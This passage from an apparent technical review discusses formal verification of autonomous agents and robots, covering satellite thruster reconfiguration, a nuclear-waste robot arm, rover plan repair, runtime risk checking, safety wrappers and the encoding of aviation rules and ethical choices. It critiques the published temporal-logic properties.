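A faulty agent that aborts whenever a thruster breaks, without trying the second fuel line, still satisfies the property. It aborts in every run in which x breaks, so the assumption is false, and an implication with a false assumption is true. AJPF would therefore report no error, although the agent never reconfigures anything.

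The property does catch other mistakes. An agent that did nothing about a broken thruster would keep waiting without aborting, and AJPF would find a run in which it never reached its position. The checker would also find an agent that changed lines but then failed to resume its manoeuvre. To exclude the agent that always gives up, an engineer could check the choice directly:

□((B broken(x) ∧ B on_line_1(x) ∧ ¬B fixed(x) ∧ ¬B aborted) ⇒ ◇A change_line(x))

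This simplified suggestion does not come from the study, and it would need refinement for runs in which a report changes while the agent is responding. Its advantage is that it assumes nothing about whether the repair works. The agent's real program has a plan that matches this requirement, so the weakness is in the published property and is no reason to think the satellite gives up too soon.

The assumption about changing lines requires little of the hardware. The abstraction engine deletes the belief that the thruster is broken before receiving a new pressure reading, so the assumption is briefly true even if the second line is empty. The agent then aborts after the next reading. The assumption about irreparable breaks excludes that run from the proof, so the proof doesn't show how likely the second line is to work.

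### Mistakes that simulation and testing had missed

Dennis and colleagues wrote the satellite software before they planned to verify it. They had already tested it on model satellites and in simulation, where a "gremlin" broke hardware. Model checking still revealed situations the agent's plans did not handle, so they added plans for them.

In one, the agent has already aborted when it receives a report that a thruster has just broken. Under a new plan, it deletes any belief that the thruster is fixed and does nothing else. In another, a thruster recovers and then breaks again. The agent now deletes its belief that the thruster is fixed and aborts.

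The existing plans covered the most obvious form of the second case. After a successful change, the thruster is on line 2, so if it breaks again the agent can derive no repair and aborts. The new plan applies when the agent believes that the thruster was fixed, has broken again and is still on line 1. No earlier plan applied in that situation, because the plan for changing lines required that the thruster had not been fixed, and the plan for aborting required that no repair was available.

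This combination can arise when reports change faster than the agent updates its record of the fuel line. The gremlin could have produced it only if someone had scheduled two failures with the right interval between them. AJPF found it because the random program could withdraw a report and deliver it again at each action.

Some of these sequences may never occur on a real satellite. The researchers could have ruled them out with another assumption, but would then have needed evidence that the sensors never behave that way. A new plan protects the agent from them whether or not they can occur. The proof does not show whether aborting is the best response. An agent with an unused second line might do better to try it, and an engineer has to judge that.

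### Four satellites change formation

A group of satellites can also reconfigure by moving into a different formation. In one version of its program, the lead agent that directs the four satellites starts with the goal of forming a square. Once it believes the square is complete, its goal becomes forming a line.

To make the change, the lead agent clears its records of the old formation, assigns new positions, sends them to the satellites and waits for their reports. A satellite that the new formation does not need receives the position "none" and reports at once that it is in place.

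As in their check of a single line, Dennis and colleagues assumed that every satellite eventually reports. Under this assumption, AJPF proved that the lead agent eventually believes the square is complete, in a search of 1,892 states that took 29 minutes 58 seconds. It also proved that whenever the lead agent believes the satellites are in a square, it eventually believes they are in a line. That search covered 3,333 states and took 1 hour 5 minutes 21 seconds.

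To keep the searches manageable, the researchers left thruster failures out of all the checks on the group. The proofs therefore do not cover a satellite whose thruster fails as it moves between the square and the line, although the lead agent has code for handling reports of failures.

The lead agent could also mistake a report about the old square formation for one about the line, because a satellite's message gives its name but not its position or formation. This could happen if the report arrived after the agent had cleared its records. The proved property would not reveal the mistake, because it requires only that the lead agent eventually believe the line is complete, and the misread report helps produce that belief.

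For the simpler case of a single line, Dennis and colleagues also checked that the lead agent never gives one satellite two positions or gives two satellites the same position. Each check covered 1,563 states and took 10 minutes 53 seconds. The formula for the first check contains an error, at least as printed in the preprint. It only requires that a satellite on the left is not both in the middle and on the right, so a satellite assigned to the left and the middle would satisfy it. Replacing "and" with "or" would correct it. They do not report either check for the change from square to line, where leftover assignments are more likely.

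### A robot arm for nuclear waste

The *Reconfigurable Autonomy* project built its main demonstrator for a plant that would sort and repackage waste from demolished nuclear buildings. *Autonomous Nuclear Waste Management* (Aitken, Shaukat and colleagues, 2018) describes the process planned at Sellafield, the largest nuclear site in the United Kingdom. Containers would arrive with incomplete records of their contents. A robot would lift out each item, cut open any sealed canisters and pack the waste more tightly. The first machines would work under remote control, because people cannot go near the waste.

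The researchers built a small version in a laboratory at Sheffield. A depth camera finds cylindrical canisters on a table and estimates their size, position and orientation. A GWENDOLEN agent decides what to do with each one, and a KUKA robot arm picks it up and moves it. Laser pointers stand in for the cutting tools so the tests do not destroy the canisters.

The robot's shared information has three parts: a description of the world, data such as maps and route plans, and a list of the robot's own components and their capabilities. The third part gives the agent some of the knowledge that the 2014 paper called for. The agent can subscribe to changes in particular entries and look up the rest when it needs them.

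After a simulated cut, the agent compares the camera's information with the result it expected. If they differ, it concludes that the cut has failed and tells the arm to try again with another tool. Dennis and colleagues describe a test of this in which a laser pointer was made to fail. The agent also considers how reliable the camera's information is.

Aitken and colleagues state that reconfiguration in the demonstrator was limited to such changes of tool. The demonstrator shows that an agent on a physical robot can detect a reported failure, choose a substitute and carry on. It provides less evidence about cutting. A laser pointer leaves no opening in a canister, so the tests could not show whether the camera would recognise one. A real tool can also fail in ways that a pointer cannot, for instance by jamming halfway through the metal.

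The paper reports no formal verification of the arm's agent. It claims only that using a rational agent "provides the possibility of scrutability and verifiability". That possibility is real, because AJPF can check GWENDOLEN programs. One useful property would be:

□(B cut_failed ⇒ ◇(A use_other_tool ∨ B no_tools_left))

An agent that kept choosing between two broken tools would satisfy even this, so an engineer would also want to prove that it eventually stops if every tool fails. A mistaken retry matters more here than an unnecessary change of fuel line, because if the camera failed to detect a successful cut, a second cut could damage whatever was inside the canister.

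### Exchanging components in ROS

The project's other approach to reconfiguration relied on the structure of ROS. A ROS robot's software consists of nodes that exchange messages, so it already forms a graph. In *Adaptation of System Configuration under the Robot Operating System*, Aitken, Veres and Judge represented a robot's functions as a tripartite graph, which has three kinds of vertices and connects only vertices of different kinds. They also defined libraries of components and an abstract "system graph" that can describe any ROS robot.

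Aitken and colleagues applied the same idea to the waste-sorting arm. Each component has a short description of its capability, such as moving an arm from one point to another. Another component with that capability can replace it if both use the same data types and means of communication. The agent requests a movement without any information about the arm's manufacturer.

This separation made the software easier to move between machines. The laboratory arm uses a controller programmed in Java, while a larger KUKA arm intended for the industrial test rig uses the company's own language. Aitken and colleagues explain that engineers can keep the agent and the vision system and replace only the parts that communicate with the arm. They describe this as a way of transferring the system to the plant, so engineers make the change, rather than the agent choosing it during the demonstration. When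 they wrote, the vision system was working at the test rig, but the rest of the software had not yet been moved there.

Matching data types is a much weaker test than comparing contracts. Two arm controllers might both accept three numbers as a position, but one reads them as metres and the other as millimetres. They might also differ in how much weight they can lift or how quickly they stop. The description of a "move arm" capability omits such differences unless someone adds them. The graph can be used to state precisely which components fit together, but Aitken and colleagues report no proof that the agent would choose a suitable one, or that the arm would remain safe during the exchange.

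Among the machines in these studies, the researchers report using AJPF to verify agents' choices only for the satellites. The programmers had listed the available fuel lines and formations beforehand, and the proofs assumed that valves, engines and messages would work. Such a proof does not cover an agent that adopts a plan nobody listed. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) propose verifying altered plans again before the agent uses them.

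## Assurance after a robot has changed its plans or software

A proof about a robot's program applies only to the version that the model checker examined. Suppose the model checker AJPF has proved that a Mars rover never drives to waypoint 3, where the ground is soft. An obstacle then blocks the route from waypoint 1 to waypoint 2, and the agent rewrites its plan to reach waypoint 2 through waypoint 3. The proof still holds for the old program, but the rover now runs a different one and drives onto the soft ground.

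Engineers have four ways to provide assurance when a robot changes its plans or software. Before deployment, they can verify every configuration the robot may adopt. They can permit only changes that preserve the properties already proved. They can have the robot verify its new program during operation, before using it. Or they can give the robot a simple mode, verified in advance, to switch to when it can no longer rely on its ordinary program.

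### Verifying the permitted configurations in advance

The satellite's programmers foresaw the switch to another fuel line, so AJPF can check that decision before launch, and no analysis is needed when the first line ruptures. Luckcuck and colleagues list a study of Turtlebot robots in which the researchers modelled each mode of operation as a timed automaton and built a module that switches between modes while the robots run.

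The number of configurations grows quickly with the number of components. A robot with ten replaceable components and three versions of each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible configurations. Programmers also have to foresee each failure. Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher (2019), in *Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents*, point out that the nuclear waste arm relied on plans written beforehand, which limited how far it could adapt to worn hardware or a changed environment, and that people make mistakes when they try to write a plan for every failure.

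In *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues consider a way to verify plans that nobody has written yet. The model checker would treat each action in a plan as a sequence of unknown actions, up to some maximum length, that could have any effect. The proof would then hold for every replacement up to that length. But the model checker would have to assume that each unknown action could leave the agent with any combination of beliefs. Programmers would have to write fail-safe plans even for the many combinations that could never occur in practice. Stringer and colleagues expect the model checker's search to be unwieldy.

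### Replacing an action with others that do the same job

A GWENDOLEN plan normally names its actions without stating what they do. Cardoso and colleagues give each action a description, made up of preconditions that must hold before it starts and postconditions that hold if it succeeds. For a move from waypoint 1 to waypoint 2, the description is:

{at(1)} move(1,2) {¬at(1), at(2)}

They describe whole plans in the same way. In one plan, the rover collects a rock sample, drives to another waypoint and transmits the data. The plan's only postcondition is that the rover has transmitted the data. The rover's final location does not matter, so the agent may change the plan to transmit from somewhere else.

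Cardoso and colleagues call a plan valid if each action's preconditions hold when the robot reaches that action. They call a replacement "rational" if the new sequence of actions is valid and achieves the original plan's postconditions whenever the original plan's preconditions hold at the start. The definition assumes that every action has its described effects and that nothing else changes the world in the meantime.

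To replace a failed action, the agent passes its other actions to a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from one state to another. For each plan containing the failed action, the agent calculates the starting state by applying the effects of the actions before the failed one. It then replaces the failed action with the planner's sequence. Cardoso and colleagues prefer this to replanning the whole mission, which can take much longer in complex problems. They also consider the verification of BDI agents better understood than that of planning.

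The method was implemented in GWENDOLEN and tried on a rover with five waypoints, twelve one-way moves and three mission plans. When the move from waypoint 1 to waypoint 2 failed, the planner replaced it in all three plans with moves from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 2. In one mission, the rover had just come from 3, so its new route was 3, 1, 3, 2. The planner was chosen because it finds an answer quickly, but it does not always find the shortest one.

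In their experiment, Cardoso and colleagues assume that another component has already detected the failure. They intend the robot to check its altered plans with a program model checker during an offline period, but they report no such check. They also do not prove that their algorithm always produces a rational replacement.

The published pseudocode for replacing a failed action gives the planner the postconditions of the whole plan as its goal, but Stringer and colleagues describe the same mechanism as aiming only for the effects of the failed action. They warn that such a patch may have side effects that prevent a later action. For example, a rover might have to raise its camera mast to follow a new route, then reach the right waypoint but be unable to continue because its next task requires the mast to be folded.

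A rational replacement can still break a safety property, as the detour over soft ground in the opening example does, because the definition concerns only the plan's final result and not the places the rover passes through. An engineer could prevent that detour by withholding from the planner every action that leads to waypoint 3. If the old program never went there and the action descriptions are correct, no new plan could send the rover there, and the engineer would not have to check again that it avoids waypoint 3. The rover might no longer reach waypoint 2, however, because the planner might find no other route.

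### A rover whose route keeps failing

In their 2020 position paper, Stringer and colleagues proposed a way to detect that an action has stopped working. An action starts as "functional", becomes "suspect" if it begins to fail, and becomes "deprecated" after repeated failures. After a single failure, the robot only tries the action again. A rover might also treat a move as failed if it took too much time or energy, even though the rover reached its destination.

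The paper's monitoring algorithm compares an action's expected effects with what the agent perceives while the action is in progress. Taken literally, it would report a failure as soon as the rover set off, because the rover would not yet be at its destination. The later system that Stringer and colleagues built in GWENDOLEN waits until the action has finished before making the comparison.

The running example is a robot that patrols waypoints 0, 1, 2 and 3. An obstacle appears between 0 and 1, and each time the robot tries to go around it, its low-level navigation brings it to 3 instead of 1. After every move, the agent logs how its beliefs changed and whether the change matched the action's description. The log holds five entries, so old failures do not accumulate over months. It now contains one successful move from 0 to 1, followed by four attempts that ended at 3.

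The agent deprecates the action after four failures, the threshold set for it, and derives a new description from the log. It gives the oldest failure a weight of 1, the next a weight of 2, and so on, then adds up the weights for each outcome. All four failures ended at 3, so that outcome scores 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. If the last two attempts had left the robot at 0, ending at 3 would have scored 1 + 2 = 3 and staying at 0 would have scored 3 + 4 = 7. The agent would then have concluded that the action has no effect, although half the failures had moved the robot to 3.

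With the new description, the planner finds that the robot can still reach waypoint 1 by way of 3. The agent changes its plan to:

`+!at(1) : {B at(0)} ← move(0,1), move(3,1), +!at(2)`

The action still called move(0,1) now takes the robot to waypoint 3. If somebody clears the obstacle, the same action will take the robot to waypoint 1 again, but the next move in the plan will start from 3. GWENDOLEN does not check an action's preconditions before starting it, so the agent will attempt that move anyway. Stringer and colleagues expect the agent to correct itself after another series of apparent failures, but until then it would be following a plan that no longer fits its surroundings.

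They tested the method on a patrol of five waypoints in which the move from waypoint 0 to waypoint 1 ended at waypoint 2. The four moves in the robot's original plan were always available, and the researchers varied the chance that each of the other moves was available. They ran each setting ten times.

| Chance that each extra move is available | Runs with a successful patch | Chance that another move leads to waypoint 1 |
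|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 of 10 | 27% |
| 20% | 7 of 10 | 49% |
| 50% | 9 of 10 | 88% |
| 70% | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| 100% | 10 of 10 | 100% |

The last column follows from the layout of the map. The faulty move still gets the robot to 2, and from there its original moves lead to 3 and 4. It can therefore reach 1 if any of those three waypoints has a move to 1. If each of these moves is available with probability q, the chance that at least one is available is 1 − (1 − q)³. The results roughly match this formula, so they mostly measure how well connected the map is. In one run with few extra moves, the patch lengthened the patrol from four moves to six.

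Stringer and colleagues leave open how often a real robot could make up for a failure by combining its remaining actions. Their method also treats each recorded change in beliefs as a single unit. If a second robot sometimes comes into view at the destination, the log records two outcomes for the same move, and the method does not add their weights together.

### What a new proof would have to assume

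A proof that the original patrol reaches waypoint 1 would need an assumption about the move:

□(A move(0,1) ⇒ ◇B at(1))

The obstacle makes this assumption false, so the proof no longer supports any conclusion about the patrol. The patched plan needs two different assumptions:

□(A move(0,1) ⇒ ◇B at(3))

□(A move(3,1) ⇒ ◇B at(1))

A model checker could use these assumptions to show that the agent eventually believes it is at waypoint 1. However, the only evidence for the first assumption is four log entries. If the attempts were independent, four arrivals in a row at waypoint 3 would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a 53% chance of ending up somewhere else. Raising the threshold would provide better evidence, but the robot would have to fail more often before adapting.

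The entries also record the agent's belief about its location. If a faulty position sensor reported waypoint 3 when the robot was at waypoint 1, the agent would replace a correct description with a false one and then change a plan that worked. Stringer and colleagues state that their system assumes accurate perception. A model checker could not detect this error, because it would receive the same false description.

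### Verifying the new program during operation

The 2020 position paper proposes checking patched plans with AJPF, but suggests that some changes may need no new check, for example if a new action achieves everything the old one did. It leaves the conditions for skipping the check to later research. The group's later implementation does not include the AJPF check. Because AJPF is slow, Stringer and colleagues consider it feasible only for robots with periods of inactivity.

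AJPF's checks of the satellite agent took between 10 seconds and 79 minutes. A rover that stands still all night would have time for checks that long, but they would use some of the energy it has to save. Cardoso and colleagues explain that the rover stays still at night because its solar panels cannot recharge it then. The rover also needs a fallback if the model checker finds a fault. It can ask the planner for another patch and check that one too, but it may have to stay where it is.

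A simpler agent language makes checking faster. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) presents the Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA), which is designed to be translated automatically into a model for PRISM. LISA treats goals as a kind of belief and handles all new events in the same reasoning cycle. The model therefore has fewer states, since it does not have to record which events are still waiting. It contains only probabilities if every plan has a different triggering condition. If several plans can respond to the same event, the model also contains choices, and PRISM can calculate the best or worst result over all possible choices.

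The test program controls an unmanned boat that looks for mines. It has ten plans, three logic rules and four percepts. If the boat finds that it has missed part of an area, it can go back at once or at the end of the mission. PRISM ran on a dual-core laptop to calculate the minimum probability of completing the mission within 100 steps.

| Model | States | Time to build | Time to check | Result |
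|---|---|---|---|---|
| With choices between plans | 270,268 | 38.1 s | 1.9 s | 0.6357 |
| With probabilities only | 157,072 | 38.1 s | 2.1 s | 0.6389 |

Izzo and colleagues propose that the boat should use such queries during a mission to choose the plan most likely to succeed. It could build the model beforehand and then run each query from its current state in about two seconds. This works while the program stays the same. If the boat adopted a new plan, it would have to rebuild the model, and the first answer would take about 40 seconds, during which the boat would travel 80 metres at 2 m/s.

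PRISM's result also depends on probabilities that the programmer supplies. The published program sets the probability of rough seas at 0.5 and the probability that the operators let a waiting boat continue at 0.6. If a reconfiguration affects one of these probabilities, someone has to estimate it again before PRISM's result can apply to the new program.

### Checking changed rules for contradictions

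A robot may also change the rules it uses to draw conclusions or to decide which actions it may take. *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning* (Qu and Veres, 2018) presents a narrower check for this case, which tests whether the rules contradict each other and whether applying them repeatedly leads to a settled result.

Each rule sets a variable to true or false when its condition holds, and the robot simultaneously applies every rule whose condition holds. Suppose a home robot has the rule "if the doorbell rings, go to the door" and a resident adds "if medicine is due, do not go to the door". If the doorbell rings when medicine is due, the two rules set the same variable to both true and false. Rules can also be unstable. If one rule turns a lamp off whenever it is on and another turns it on whenever it is off, the lamp will keep switching on and off forever.

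The robot may not know the value of every variable, and 20 unknown yes-or-no variables have more than a million possible combinations of values. Qu and Veres represent these combinations with binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that let a model checker process many of them at once. They also prove that checking stability reduces to finding which combinations the rules can reach, which is simpler than checking a general temporal formula. They implemented their algorithms in the model checker MCMAS and intend them for use by programmers and by robots in real time.

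When the check fails, it produces a counterexample. The robot might respond by collecting more sensor data or considering another action, but Qu and Veres do not address how it should resolve the contradiction. Their check can reject a bad change, but it cannot establish that a change is safe, because it would accept rules that consistently sent the robot into danger.

### Recalculating risk as conditions change

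In runtime quantitative verification, a robot keeps a probabilistic model of itself and its surroundings, updates the probabilities from its observations, and uses a model checker to calculate whether it still meets its requirements. If it does not, it looks for a configuration that does. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes one such approach, the ENTRUST methodology of Calinescu and colleagues. ENTRUST combines verification before deployment and during operation to support assurance cases for systems that may reconfigure themselves.

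*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated autonomous ship. ODD stands for operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to work safely. The paper's method, SAVE, divides these conditions into situations. In the ship example, each situation is defined by the number of nearby vessels of each of two types (none, few or many) and the time to a possible collision (short or long), which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 situations.

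Tests before deployment supply the probabilities of moving from each situation to another or to a failure. During the voyage, SAVE updates these probabilities and uses PRISM to calculate the probability of failure within the next 50 situations. If that probability is too high, SAVE finds the situation that exceeds the limit by the most and turns it into a dead end in the model. It then repeats the calculation, blocking up to four situations.

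In tests on 20 variants in which a fixed controller violated at least one requirement, SAVE found an acceptable controller for 14. In the other six, the ship still violated the requirement on near-collisions.

The requirements were very weak. The probability of having too little time to react had to stay below 0.99, and the probability of a near-collision within 50 situations had to stay below 0.95. If the risk were the same in every situation, the second limit would allow a near-collision in almost 6% of them. The experiments therefore show that the calculation can trigger a change of controller, but not that the ship is safe after the change.

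Making a situation a dead end also lowers the calculated risk, in a way that may not reflect real conditions at sea. In the model, the ship stops there and nothing more happens. Vázquez and colleagues interpret this as a crash stop, an emergency manoeuvre to avoid collision. A real ship takes time to stop, and another vessel could still hit it. The guarantee applies to the updated model, so relying on it at sea means assuming that stopping is safe in each blocked situation.

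The researchers represented unforeseen conditions by randomly changing the probabilities of moving between situations. SAVE would have more difficulty with something missing from its list, such as a drifting container that the robot's sensors classify as open water. A longer list would cover more cases but take longer to check. In the running-time tests, every situation could lead to every other, so doubling the number of situations roughly quadrupled the number of transitions.

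### Searching for a configuration that meets the requirements

A robot can also include the requirements in its search for a new configuration instead of choosing one first and checking it afterwards. Swanbeck and Pryor (2026) do this for hardware, software and behaviour together in *Lifelong Robot Recomposition via Persistent Categorical Modeling*. They describe each component by what it requires and provides, without modelling how it works inside. Their framework, based on category theory, treats a robot as a circuit of these connected components.

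The system translates the circuit into a formula for a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions. Suppose a rover's laser scanner breaks and its navigation software needs distances accurate to 10 cm. The solver might select a lower driving speed, a pair of cameras and a program that calculates distances from their images. If no configuration works, the system can identify the conflicting requirements and the smallest change that would restore operation. It can also look for a solution that changes as little of the robot as possible.

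Swanbeck and Pryor compared their system with several planners on a deployed robot's computer. They also demonstrated it in a search-and-rescue scenario, where the robot detected that it was no longer fit for its task, calculated new configurations and adopted them. This goes further than replacing an action in a plan, because the robot can change the components that make the action possible.

The solver guarantees that a configuration satisfies the conditions in the formula, but it does not examine the components' code. Because the search includes the requirements, they don't need a separate check, but the robot still depends on correct descriptions of components that it may never have used together.

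### Updating the evidence after a change

A change to a robot may invalidate only some of the evidence in its assurance case. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose the Continuous Assurance Framework to track which evidence is affected. The framework covers the robot's design, operation and later changes, and links each claim in the assurance case to the model or test that supports it.

While the robot operated, monitors would check assumptions and track a confidence score for each claim. If a monitor detected a violation, or a score fell below a threshold such as 0.95, the framework would reopen the claim. After a software update, it would classify each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. Engineers would then decide which evidence to replace first, based on its importance for safety and the effort required.

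So far the researchers have implemented only the design phase. They wrote a plugin, PRISM2GSN, which runs PRISM and turns the results into part of an assurance case. They illustrate it with a robot that measures radiation at four waypoints in a nuclear store. Engineers still have to link results from the model checker FDR4 by hand and add the labels that the later phases would use. The researchers have yet to develop the monitors and the analysis of changes.

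As described, the plugin starts when an engineer saves the properties file. If the engineer changed only the robot's model, the old argument would stay in place until somebody saved the properties again. This is a significant gap for a robot that changes itself, because its program often changes while its requirements stay the same.

Automatic updates can also preserve a mistake in a requirement. Abeywickrama and colleagues say that one property guarantees the robot will always enter its cautious mode when radiation reaches the warning level. But the formula requires only that, with probability 1, the robot is eventually in that mode at some moment when radiation is at the warning level. A robot that responded to the first warning and ignored all later ones would satisfy the formula, and the plugin would add that result to the assurance case after every change.

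### Switching to a verified safe mode

The inspection robot in this example also has a "safety wrapper" that could stay the same while the robot's plans change. The wrapper sits between the navigation software and the program that controls the wheels, and it can block the navigation software's commands. In the wrapper's Patrol mode, the robot drives at full speed. If radiation exceeds one threshold, the wrapper switches to Caution mode and slows the robot down. If radiation exceeds a higher threshold, it switches to Emergency Retrieval mode and stops the robot.

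The researchers used FDR4 to prove that the wrapper is deterministic and never reaches a state from which it cannot continue. The model has 209 states, with 415 transitions without timing and 624 with it. They also specified that once the wrapper enters Emergency Retrieval mode, it must stay there until the mission ends. Engineers who verify the wrapper for every command it might receive can replace the navigation software without repeating that proof, as long as the new software uses the same commands.

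A small component like this avoids much of the difficulty of checking a new plan in time, because the robot can enter the safe mode immediately and stay there while a model checker examines the new program. But the wrapper protects the robot only from the dangers it was designed to detect. If a new plan sent the robot over soft ground where radiation was low, the wrapper could let the commands through.

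Stopping may also have a cost. The robot halts where radiation is at its highest, so its electronics continue to receive a large dose and somebody has to retrieve it. (One passage in the paper describes this mode as an immediate withdrawal, but the model stops the robot in place.)

In a 2020 position paper, Stringer and colleagues recommend a controlled stop where it would be unsafe for a robot to learn from failure, giving autonomous drones as an example. A drone in flight can stop only by landing or hovering, and both require working motors and enough battery power. A proof about its landing plan would therefore need its own assumptions about the motors and battery. If the failure that made the drone abandon its mission had also damaged a motor, the drone might no longer be able to carry out the plan verified as its safe mode.

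## Legal and ethical rules as specifications, and proofs as evidence for certification

A drone making an emergency landing shares the sky with other aircraft, and pilots already have rules for sharing it. In the United Kingdom these are the Rules of the Air, which are about 15,000 words long. The manufacturer of a conventional aircraft has to show that the aircraft is safe but can assume that a qualified crew will fly it. If software takes over the crew's decisions, the manufacturer also has to show that the software makes them properly.

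In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues proposed translating the Rules of the Air into temporal logic and model checking the program that replaces the pilot. They warned that obeying the rules would be only part of the evidence needed for certification, in which an independent body decides whether a system complies with regulations.

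### Three rules for an agent pilot

Webster and colleagues chose three rules. Two aircraft approaching each other head-on must both turn right if there is a danger of collision. Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless the pilot has other instructions. No aircraft may taxi without permission.

They left out rules about specific heights and distances, because their model contained neither. Other rules depend on what is likely, what a pilot expects or what another pilot intends, and these are much harder to express in logic.

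The pilot was a GWENDOLEN agent with 44 plans. It received messages from a simulated collision sensor, a navigation system and an air traffic controller. For this agent, the head-on rule becomes:

□(B object_approaching ⇒ B direction(right))

AJPF took minutes or hours to prove this formula and one for each of the other two rules. The researchers also wrote a simpler pilot, without beliefs or goals, for the model checker SPIN, which needed only milliseconds.

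The rules on head-on approaches and aerodrome turns can conflict, because an aircraft near an aerodrome may have to turn right to avoid a collision. The agent prioritises avoiding the collision. The researchers removed this priority to imitate a typical programming mistake, so that the agent started to turn right and then turned left to resume its course. AJPF found the fault when it checked the head-on rule.

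The SPIN version of the formula for aerodrome turns makes an exception when an object is approaching, but the AJPF version does not. Suppose the agent is near an aerodrome with no other instructions, and believes both that it should change heading and that an object is approaching. One formula then requires it to believe that its direction is right, and the other forbids this. Both proofs can be correct only if the agent never holds all these beliefs at once. It may never do so because, in the published plans, the agent deals only with the collision warning when one arrives together with a request to change heading. The two formulas alone do not show how the program resolves the conflict.

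A good pilot sometimes has to break the head-on rule. If the approaching aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and turning right would bring the two aircraft together. Webster and colleagues therefore gave the agent beliefs about the other pilot's intention and new plans for turning left in this case. The agent then no longer satisfied the original formula, so they replaced it with separate formulas for an intention to turn right, an intention to turn left and an unknown intention, and proved all three with AJPF. They see no real conflict with the law, since people expect the same judgement of a human pilot. But the proof now concerns a rule that they rewrote, so a regulator would have to accept their exception as well as their proof.

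### What the head-on rule lost in translation

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) extended the work to 23 properties and a more detailed simulated aircraft, VEC123. Some properties came from the Rules of the Air, and others from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good practice expected of pilots but not spelled out in the rules.

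VEC123's agent does not choose which way to turn. When it learns of an intruder, it changes the flight phase to "emergency avoid", and a separate route planner works out the turn. The head-on rule becomes:

□(B intruder ⇒ ◇B emergency_avoid)

The formula no longer specifies a right turn, so an aircraft whose planner always turned left would satisfy it. It also sets no deadline, although two aircraft flying towards each other may have only seconds to turn. Nor does it cover intruders that the sensor misses.

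Webster and colleagues consider the translation adequate because they assume that the sensor reports every intruder and that the planner steers to the right. They use the same formula for two other rules because, in their view, entering the emergency phase is all this agent can do to avoid a collision. One rule forbids flying dangerously close to other aircraft, and the other makes the commander responsible for avoiding collisions even when air traffic control has given clearance. One proof therefore supports three legal requirements, but only together with evidence about the sensor, the planner and the flight controls.

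One of the airmanship properties requires the agent to stop trying to complete its mission once the mission is complete. Another requires it to keep that goal until it believes it has succeeded, so it may never abandon an impossible mission. The researchers acknowledge that letting the agent give up might be preferable.

### Five hundred feet and a forgotten fuel reading

A proof about beliefs such as "intruder" cannot establish how far apart two aircraft stay. To check a rule that aircraft must keep at least 500 feet from other vehicles, the researchers added positions, headings and speeds to the agent's simulated environment. (The rule is part of the regulations on low flying, but they applied it throughout the flight.) In their scenario, an intruder flies straight at VEC123 and never changes course. The environment gives the agent the belief separation_unsafe whenever the gap falls below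 500 feet, and the property is:

□¬B separation_unsafe

AJPF first checked this with a sensor that detects aircraft at 20,000 feet. With everything fixed, there was only one possible run, and the researchers concede that such a check looks much like a test. They then let AJPF vary the sensor's range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, and the property held in all 1,001 cases. However, the intruder kept the same speed, heading and starting point, so the result covers one encounter with many sensor ranges.

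The researchers compared the model with a detailed flight simulator, using the 20,000-foot sensor:

| Version | Smallest separation |
|---|---|
| Model with instant turns | 1,129 feet |
| Model with turns of 0.83° per second | 929 feet |
| Flight simulator | 820 feet |

The aircraft kept its distance in every version, but even after the correction, the model overestimated the separation by 109 feet, which is an error in the dangerous direction. With the same error in another encounter, a separation of 600 feet in the model would be 491 feet in the simulator. The researchers suggest that the remaining difference may arise because their model leaves out the time an aircraft takes to roll into a turn.

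Adding physical detail can also make a check less thorough. A model that switches the collision warning on and off covers both situations the agent could face. In a model with realistic flight paths, an intruder might never come close enough to trigger the warning, and AJPF would then never examine the agent's response. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different amounts of detail.

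Model checking also found a mistake that the simulated flights had not revealed. One property required the agent to eventually delete each belief about its fuel level. The agent asked for a fuel reading at three points in the mission but deleted the reading at only two, so it kept the one from before take-off. Near the end of a flight, it might believe that it had both 200 litres and 20, and approve a route using the wrong figure. The simulated aircraft had always carried plenty of fuel, so the mistake had never mattered. AJPF reported the violation in less than six minutes, but needed almost two hours to prove the property after the researchers corrected the plan.

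### Choosing the least bad plan

Sometimes every option available to an autonomous system breaks a rule. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) argues that such systems will inevitably face complex ethical decisions, as well as choices about whether to obey a rule. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues proposed an unmanned aircraft agent that ranks its possible plans by the ethical principles they violate and carries out the best one. They verified that the agent behaves unethically only when it has no plan that is more ethical.

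The following small example, which is not theirs, shows how such a choice works. An unmanned aircraft loses its engine and has to land. Its designers have given it three principles, with the most serious first:

1. Do not endanger people.
2. Do not damage other people's property.
3. Do not enter closed airspace.

| Plan | Principles broken |
|---|---|
| Glide to an airfield inside closed airspace | 3 |
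| Land on crops inside closed airspace | 2 and 3 |
| Land on a busy road | 1 |

The agent compares plans by the most serious principle each one breaks. It prefers landing on the airfield to landing on the crops, and the crops to the road. If the airfield is too far away, it lands on the crops, even though that plan breaks two principles and landing on the road would break only one.

An engineer could express the requirement in two formulas:

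□(A land_on_crops ⇒ ¬B available(airfield))

□(A land_on_road ⇒ (¬B available(airfield) ∧ ¬B available(crops)))

The model checker would try all eight combinations of available plans. A correct agent chooses the airfield in four, the crops in two and the road in one. In the remaining case it has no plan.

An agent that never chose a plan would satisfy both formulas while the aircraft fell, so the engineer would also have to check that the agent eventually chooses a plan if it has one. The first formula could also fail after a correct choice, because A stays true until the agent's next action. This would happen if the agent correctly chose the crops and then received a report that the airfield was within reach after all. To prevent this, the engineer would need to record which plans were available when the agent chose.

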